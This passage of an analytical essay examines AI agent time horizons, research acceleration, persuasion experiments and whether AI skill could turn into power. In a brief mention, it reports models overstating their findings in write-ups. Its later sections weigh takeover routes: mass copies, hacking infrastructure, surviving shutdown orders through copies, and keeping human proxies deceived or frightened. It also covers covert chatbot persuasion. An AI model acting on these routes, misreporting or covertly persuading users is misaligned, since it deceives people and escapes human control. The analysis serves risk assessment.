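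A short computer program could add these numbers without any errors, so the experiment is a poor guide to how long an agent with ordinary software tools can work. It also treats every mistake as final, whereas a programmer whose code fails a test can fix it. If an agent makes errors in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an error in place, and the task length it has a 50% chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing errors can therefore help as much as making fewer of them. But an agent can only repair errors it notices, and if it has misread its instructions, its work may still pass every test it writes for itself.

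### Half-lives

Most real tasks have no agreed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of skilled-human working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is the same however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

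success = 0.5^(t/h)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

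Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts that Claude would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error.

Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

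success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the overall length scale. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of *k* around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters most far from the 50% point, as the following figures for a worker with a 50% horizon of ten hours show:

| Curve | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a 100-hour task |
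|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 9 minutes | 0.1% |
| Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 31 seconds | 6% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 0.4 seconds | 20% |

The middle column is implausible if taken literally, because people don't fail one in a hundred half-second tasks. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

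A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even if agents don't become more reliable as they get into a task. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. A single curve fitted to these results shows the hazard falling from 27.5% in the first hour to 14.8% in the third, although the hazard never changes within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the usual kind, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

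Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. Accuracy measured on short tasks can therefore overstate how well an agent will do on long ones, even before errors accumulate.

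### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits the curve

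success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length and *h* is the 50% horizon. The time the agent takes doesn't enter the calculation, and it is typically several times shorter than the human time.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In a January 2026 update, METR calculated that the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase every year. In the same report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks.

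Scaling laws for text prediction don't explain growth this fast. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes 90 times the compute and that frontier compute grows 11.4-fold a year. At those rates, the task-length formula gives horizons that grow by only 45% a year. Training on whole tasks, longer reasoning and better error correction probably account for much of the difference.

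The trend is better established than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

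### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

METR times skilled people who are new to the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need 30 minutes, so an agent that completes the task might save the employer half an hour of that person's time.

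METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In its November update, METR added some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

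A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. METR's results for GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. GPT-5 completes only about two-thirds of these tasks at least once, even with repeated attempts.

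The value of an agent that fails half the time depends on how cheaply someone can tell whether it has succeeded. If a failed attempt means that a person has to do the whole task, using the agent saves money when

cost of the attempt + cost of checking < chance of success × cost of human work

Suppose a task costs $1,000 in human labour, and an agent can attempt it for $20 and succeeds half the time. If checking the result takes an hour and costs $100, trying the agent first costs $620 on average, including the cases where a person must take over. If checking costs $600, the average rises to $1,120, which is more than the cost of having a person do the task from the start. An employer who skips the check pays only $20 but gets a faulty result half the time.

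### Faster coding and slower projects

Research involves more than coding. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain the limits of parallel computing, shows how much the rest matters. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and everything else stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of the time on a project, coding twice as fast makes the project 1.25 times as fast, and coding ten times as fast makes it 1.56 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. To go further, AI has to take over other parts of the work. If it did both the coding and half of the remaining work ten times as fast, the project would be 2.7 times as fast.

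Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, applies similar reasoning to the growth in code output at Anthropic. If each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, and that other work used to take half of people's time, eliminating coding time can at most double the amount of code. Any larger increase must come from AI help with the other work or from code that nobody would have bothered to write before. One commenter on Kwa's analysis described a team that now writes such extra code to test more product ideas, but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Code output can therefore grow much faster than research does.

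Amdahl's law is about time. The economist Michael Kremer described a similar limit on quality in 1993. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one cheap part made thousands of good ones worthless. In simplified form,

value of the product = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is the value if everything goes right and each *q* is the quality of one step, between 0 and 1. The task-length formula is the special case in which every step has the same quality.

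Suppose a research project has five steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. If each has a quality of 0.9 and these qualities multiply, the project achieves 59% of its possible value. Raising the quality of writing and running the code to 0.99 increases that to 71%. But if the choice of question has a quality of only 0.2, the same improvement raises the value from 13% to 16%. A weak step reduces the benefit of improving any other step. By the same logic, as AI gets better at coding, a company gains more from people who choose good questions.

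Both models leave out ways of working around a weak step. Researchers who can code with little effort may run 50 experiments instead of choosing the five most promising, and many attempts at a task can replace one good attempt if a reliable test can pick out a good one. Kremer assumed that quantity can't substitute for quality within a step, which is often true of judgement but less often true of code.

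### Measured effects on developers and research

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports METR's first trial of AI tools. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

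In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result could be distinguished from no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because developers had begun to withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are the tasks where AI helps most.

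Developers' experience differed from what METR measured, which is a reason to distrust surveys. In a May 2026 review, METR judged that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Success rates on real assignments avoid part of this problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing complex code for running models.

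These rates are much lower than METR's horizons suggest. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's curve gives an agent with a 27-hour horizon a 90% chance on a three-hour task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two kinds of data at 80% success and finds that extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Some of it could also come from how researchers choose tasks, since they may use simpler tools for routine work and give agents the awkward cases. Still, a company that used METR's horizon to decide what to delegate would see agents fail about half the time on tasks that the curve predicts they would usually complete.

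Agents have done even worse at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both could write the code and run the experiments, so the result fits Kremer's account, in which one weak step holds back the strong ones. They also overstated their findings in their write-ups, which adds to the work of checking them.

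Yet AI already seems to speed up research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase, which would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

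By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.8 times requires AI to have taken over at least 44% of the work, more than the coding share in the example above. But the speed-up estimate is fragile. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

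Researchers also disagree about how bottlenecks will affect progress. In an earlier report from September 2026, OpenAI expected them to keep overall progress behind its measures of coding and experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Both can be right, because under Amdahl's law a bottleneck has little effect at first. For example, if a tenth of research can't be sped up, a company can still double its overall research speed by doing the rest 2.25 times as fast.

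### What ten times the effective compute adds

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on an estimate of how much better AI researchers become as effective compute grows. Tom Davidson, who models such explosions at Forethought, assumed that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research four times as fast. When he checked this figure using a different method, he got 2.2 times.

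The check started with a survey of researchers at AI companies, whose answers implied that a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median ones. Davidson combined this with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a good AI researcher from a better one. If each tenfold increase in effective compute makes progress 2.2 times as fast, going from median to top takes about 2.3 tenfold increases, or 200 times the effective compute.

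The difference between the two figures compounds with each tenfold increase. After six increases, a factor of 2.2 makes research about 110 times as fast, while a factor of 4 makes it about 4,100 times as fast.

Davidson thought 2.2 might be too low because it implies that a company would do better to run twice as many copies of its current model than to double the training compute and get a more capable one. He found that implausible. In one of his illustrations, three times as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, so twice as many make it 1.29 times as fast. Doubling the training compute makes progress only 1.27 times as fast at 2.2 per tenfold increase, but 1.52 times as fast at 4 per tenfold increase.

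Neither figure has much support beyond the human range. Davidson's method converts each improvement in quality into an equivalent number of extra researchers and assumes that every further step helps as much as the last. Returns might increase instead, because the first AI to surpass all humans could easily find ideas that nobody before it could have had. Researchers could test this by checking whether the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best is worth more than similar gaps lower down. Bottlenecks lower returns, since even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

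### From output to revenue

Customers already pay a lot for AI work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. That is close to how fast time horizons are currently growing, but any two quantities that grow exponentially will look related for a while.

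The acceleration may also come from the faster-growing company making up a larger share of combined revenue. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

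AI companies' revenue is a cost to their customers, whose own gains are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The other 63% may still benefit from AI without earning more. A firm whose cost for a job falls from $1,000 to $600 earns an extra $400 as long as its rivals still pay $1,000. Once they adopt the same tools, competition pushes the price down by up to $400, and the benefit passes to the firm's clients. Flat profits could equally mean that slower steps elsewhere in the business limit the gains from faster coding, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

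Sellers of AI face the same competition. Todd expects them to charge less than the work is worth because rivals offer open models that anyone can download. The largest profits currently go to Nvidia, which makes most of the scarce chips that these sellers all buy. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026.

An AI developer can still turn a temporary lead into a stronger market position by spending its revenue on more computing power. Each tenfold increase in compute speeds up its research by a factor of 2.2 to 4, which may extend the lead. The developer keeps this advantage only if rivals can't raise as much money from investors, copy its methods or buy the same chips.

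## From skill to influence and control over people

A developer that wants more money or chips has to get them from other people. Skill at persuasion helps, and researchers can measure that skill by asking people their opinions before and after someone tries to persuade them.

### How far a conversation shifts an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Each model had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, talking to GPT-4.5 shifted the average final rating by 10.5 percentage points towards the model's side, and talking to a March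 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted it by 11.8.

The experiments also showed what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
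| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The first row follows the logarithmic pattern seen in chess. At that rate, adding ten points through computing power alone would take more than six tenfold increases. For single written messages, returns diminish even faster. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people and found the best models barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come only from writing coherently and staying on topic, which smaller models can also learn to do.

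Training for persuasion helped more. Choosing the most promising of several replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could do the same, so persuasive skill needn't be limited to the richest developers.

The 2025 experiments suggest that an AI using the best combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

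### AI against trained persuaders

Shifting an opinion by 12 points is superhuman only if people can't do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best persuaders in most of the human groups could win up to £1,000.

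| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of an online survey panel | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
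| AI limited to human speed and message length | – | about 10 |
| AI at full speed | – | about 13 |

The first two studies included everyone in the table except the canvassers. None of these 275 people, who included four world champion debaters, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Speed explains most of the gap. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a debater's pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Groups that made more claims shifted opinions further, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

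A single score for persuasiveness therefore reflects both the quality of an argument and its length. The AI was roughly as good as an elite debater at arguing in few words and far better at producing many. That advantage would matter less with an audience that won't read long messages, and nobody has shown how large it would be in speech or between people who know each other.

### Changed minds and changed behaviour

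Someone who wants power usually needs people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments that asked a total of 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

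An AI system's effect on people's opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still added 16 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign that chose an AI by its score for changing minds could pick the wrong one for getting supporters to act.

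The contest with human persuaders also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Experienced fundraising canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. That is a large lead in skill, but raising £1 million at 21 pence a conversation would take about 4.7 million conversations with people who had just received a bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers on a new donation.

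### Exposure, time, trust and competing messages

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance. Adding the passage of time gives a rough formula for influence on a whole population:

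lasting shift = share of people reached × shift per person reached × share of the shift that remains

The effects of persuasion fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the human–AI contest after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

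If a chatbot with the AI's effect talks to 1% of voters, it shifts the average opinion by 0.13 points at first, which shrinks to 0.02 points some months later. A leaflet that shifts its readers by half a point but reaches half of all voters has an immediate effect of 0.25 points, almost twice the chatbot's. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on the effect per person.

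Repeated conversations could make up for some of the decay. If each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any shift survives to the next month, the total after each conversation approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or 16.7 points, and falls to 6.7 before the next one. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that partisan media's effects accumulate in this way.

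In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested repeated persuasion in ordinary use. They had 3,160 people use a chatbot they had built for help with everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them.

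| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is within the margin of error. Low exposure was part of the problem. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But low exposure can't explain the whole difference, because even among users who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. These users saw passing mentions, which are a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument.

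A company could instruct its chatbot to persuade more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The need to keep users' trust therefore limits how much a company can persuade people through a product they are free to stop using.

Reaching people also costs money. Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign using chatbots would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A $1 million budget would therefore persuade about 13,500 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The models in that study were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, so newer ones might do better. However, the researchers also found that traditional campaigns were much easier to expand.

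In most of these experiments only one side speaks, but in a political campaign both sides can use AI. If opposing effects cancel, an AI arguing against an elite debater gains about 5 points, and an AI arguing against an equally good AI gains nothing. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a case where the effects wouldn't cancel, in which an AI influences a person's allies and social media as well as the person, so that most of what they hear supports the same view. According to the essay, the truth probably wouldn't win out in these conditions. That is plausible, but the AI would first need access to most of the sources people get information from, which conversational skill alone doesn't provide.

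### Ability and position among people

Career records can show what people gain from ability over decades, whereas persuasion experiments last months. Sweden's records are unusually good because for many years nearly all young men took a cognitive ability test when they enlisted for military service. Researchers have linked those scores to the men's later jobs and pay.

*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used records of 59,000 men and found that average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

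The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, draw on another Swedish study, by Dal Bó and colleagues, which includes these averages for men:

| Occupation | Test score, in SDs above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
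| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

About one man in five scores higher than the average head of a large company. Doctors also score higher than these company heads, but earn a third as much and command far fewer people. Barak and Edelman conclude that processing information quickly can't be the key to leadership, because if it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

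The data show that traits other than cognitive ability matter a great deal. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) found that the median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. Even so, far more men are in that top 5% than there are top jobs.

But ability can have a real effect even when the average score is modest. Suppose companies choose the best man in a thousand on some overall index of suitability. The chosen men average 3.4 SDs above the mean on that index. If they average only 0.85 SDs above the mean on the cognitive test, the correlation between test and index is 0.85/3.4, or 0.25. If the relationship is linear, a candidate who is average in every other way would need a test score about 12 SDs above the mean to get the job. No person has such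 a score. An AI might, but the Swedish scale stops at 2 SDs above the mean, so we can't tell from it whether the relationship stays linear that far.

Family matters too, since someone who inherits most of a company's shares controls the company whatever their test score. But family doesn't explain everything, because Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians scored higher than the general population even after allowing for family background. A person's position also adds to their income and influence, as the economics of superstar pay shows for chief executives.

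### Individual intelligence and large numbers

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that intelligence gave people their power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he lives in a society that has accumulated knowledge and tools over many generations. If Bob became twice as clever, he would earn a larger share of what society produces, but he wouldn't get technology that was twice as good.

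Grace's comparison is convincing for a single mind. She points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

AI systems can be copied, though, so a modest level of skill can provide a large amount of labour. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He argues that the copies wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, because that many could do research, earn money and plan together.

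Grace's objection and Karnofsky's reply differ less than they seem to. Grace writes that the outcome probably depends on the total amount of new cognitive labour. She thinks AI systems could probably take over the world if their combined ability equalled that of a million human civilisations, but probably not if it only slightly exceeded von Neumann's. Grace and Karnofsky disagree about how many capable copies will exist, how soon, and how many will pursue their own goals.

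Karnofsky's number depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, and models that reason at length need more. Greenblatt's scenario, described earlier, starts with the labour of a million researchers, which is hundreds of times less. Copies also share blind spots, so a hundred million of them are less useful than a hundred million different people. They also can't do physical work without machines. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into huge plants for producing uranium and plutonium, and more physicists would not have built them.

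### Trust and delegation

Even a very capable AI system needs someone to give it work. Grace argues that employers have a reason to prefer people, or people with simpler tools, because nobody can yet verify what an AI system values. If AI systems can't own property, their wages go to their owners, so an AI that is excellent at its job could make its owner rich without gaining any resources of its own.

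The opposing argument is that institutions will delegate to whoever performs best, because those that refuse will lose to rivals that delegate. But they can only do this if they can recognise the best performer. Suppose an AI chief executive adds 2 percentage points to a company's annual return, while luck moves the return up or down by 20 points. A board would need about 400 years of results to be reasonably sure that the gain wasn't luck. If copies of the same AI ran 400 companies whose luck was independent, one year would be enough. No human executive could build a record that quickly, so copying could help AI systems earn trust as well as do more work.

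A system's good record shows how it behaves while its owners can still replace it, but is weaker evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Competition can push a board to accept the risk that it will then behave worse, especially if the harm would fall mostly on others.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that technology made people powerful while their brains stayed the same, and that AI is another technology that can increase human power. They conclude that society should focus on limiting the power it gives AI systems, however intelligent those systems are. This is sound if people can set and maintain those limits, but competition might erode them, and a system that is good at hacking might gain access that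 nobody gave it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has barely held so far, because the best bots have matched a team of professionals. The persuasion prediction is harder to judge. AI has clearly beaten experts at changing opinions, but giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly counts as acting against one's own interests.

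### Long plans and borrowed tools

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. They expect its advantage to shrink for plans that take years and involve many people, because the results become unpredictable for everyone. By their reasoning, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have a significant advantage.

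Although foresight is limited, an agent can win a long contest without a long plan, much as a spacecraft reaches Mars through repeated corrections. In the gambler's-ruin calculation, the better player plans only the next bet, yet a small edge can make that player nearly certain to win.

The argument also requires that people with AI tools can keep up with AI systems working alone, which chess gives reason to doubt. Barak and Edelman note that human-engine teams consistently beat engines in the 1990s and 2000s, but that tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. Speed creates a similar problem in persuasion. If a person has to read and approve every message, the AI slows towards human pace, and at that pace it lost its advantage over debaters. To get the full benefit of a fast tool, people have to let it act before they check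 its work, which means giving up some control over it.

Barak and Edelman's case is stronger where speed matters less. A board choosing where to build a factory loses little by spending a week questioning its AI adviser. Grace makes the same point about calculators. A person making a single large financial decision benefits almost as much from having a calculator as from being good at mental arithmetic. She adds that some tasks have a performance ceiling too low for AI to do much better than people.

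### An advantage in one domain

An AI might not need to be better than people at everything if one skill gave it access to the rest. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army numbered in the tens of thousands. Horses, steel weapons and surprise were decisive in that encounter, and holding the emperor gave the Spaniards power over his subjects. But disease and civil war had already weakened the empire, the Spaniards relied on local allies, and resistance continued for decades.

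The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. This overwhelming advantage in one kind of weapon didn't prevent the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Using the advantage would have meant a terrible war.

For one skill to be decisive, it must give the people who have it control over something their opponents need and can't defend, and they must be willing to use it before their opponents adapt. Hacking could meet these conditions where computers run the banks, power stations and weapons. The victims' best defence would be to disconnect the machines, which is less disruptive for a bank's website than for a national power grid.

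### What control depends on

Influence works through other people's choices, so they can still refuse, while control determines the outcome even if they do. A system administrator of ordinary ability controls a server that a brilliant colleague can't access without the password. The colleague might influence the administrator by persuading them to help, or take control directly by breaking in. Tests can measure skill at persuasion and hacking, but they don't show who already has the password.

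Ownership and law can turn small differences into complete control. A shareholder with 51% of the votes can appoint a company's directors over everyone else's objections, while a shareholder with 49% can lose every vote. Similarly, if one voter in a hundred switches sides in an election, the gap between two candidates changes by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race. Tiny effects on opinion can therefore determine who governs, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. But the candidate holds the office, and any influence the persuader has afterward depends on the candidate's gratitude.

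These rules work only while people enforce them. A court can order a company to switch off an AI system, but someone has to carry out the order. If there are copies of the system on other computers, or if the company depends on it to operate, the court may have less control in practice than in law. An AI with no legal rights could also act through a person who signs contracts and opens bank accounts for it. That person could keep the money or go to the police, so the AI would have to keep them loyal, frightened or deceived.

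Using force also depends on other people. A dictator can't arrest a million protesters alone and needs police and soldiers who obey. Governments have fallen when their troops refused to fire, however cunning their leaders were. Machines that did the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check. Control would then belong to whoever could give the machines orders, or to the machines themselves if they stopped obeying.
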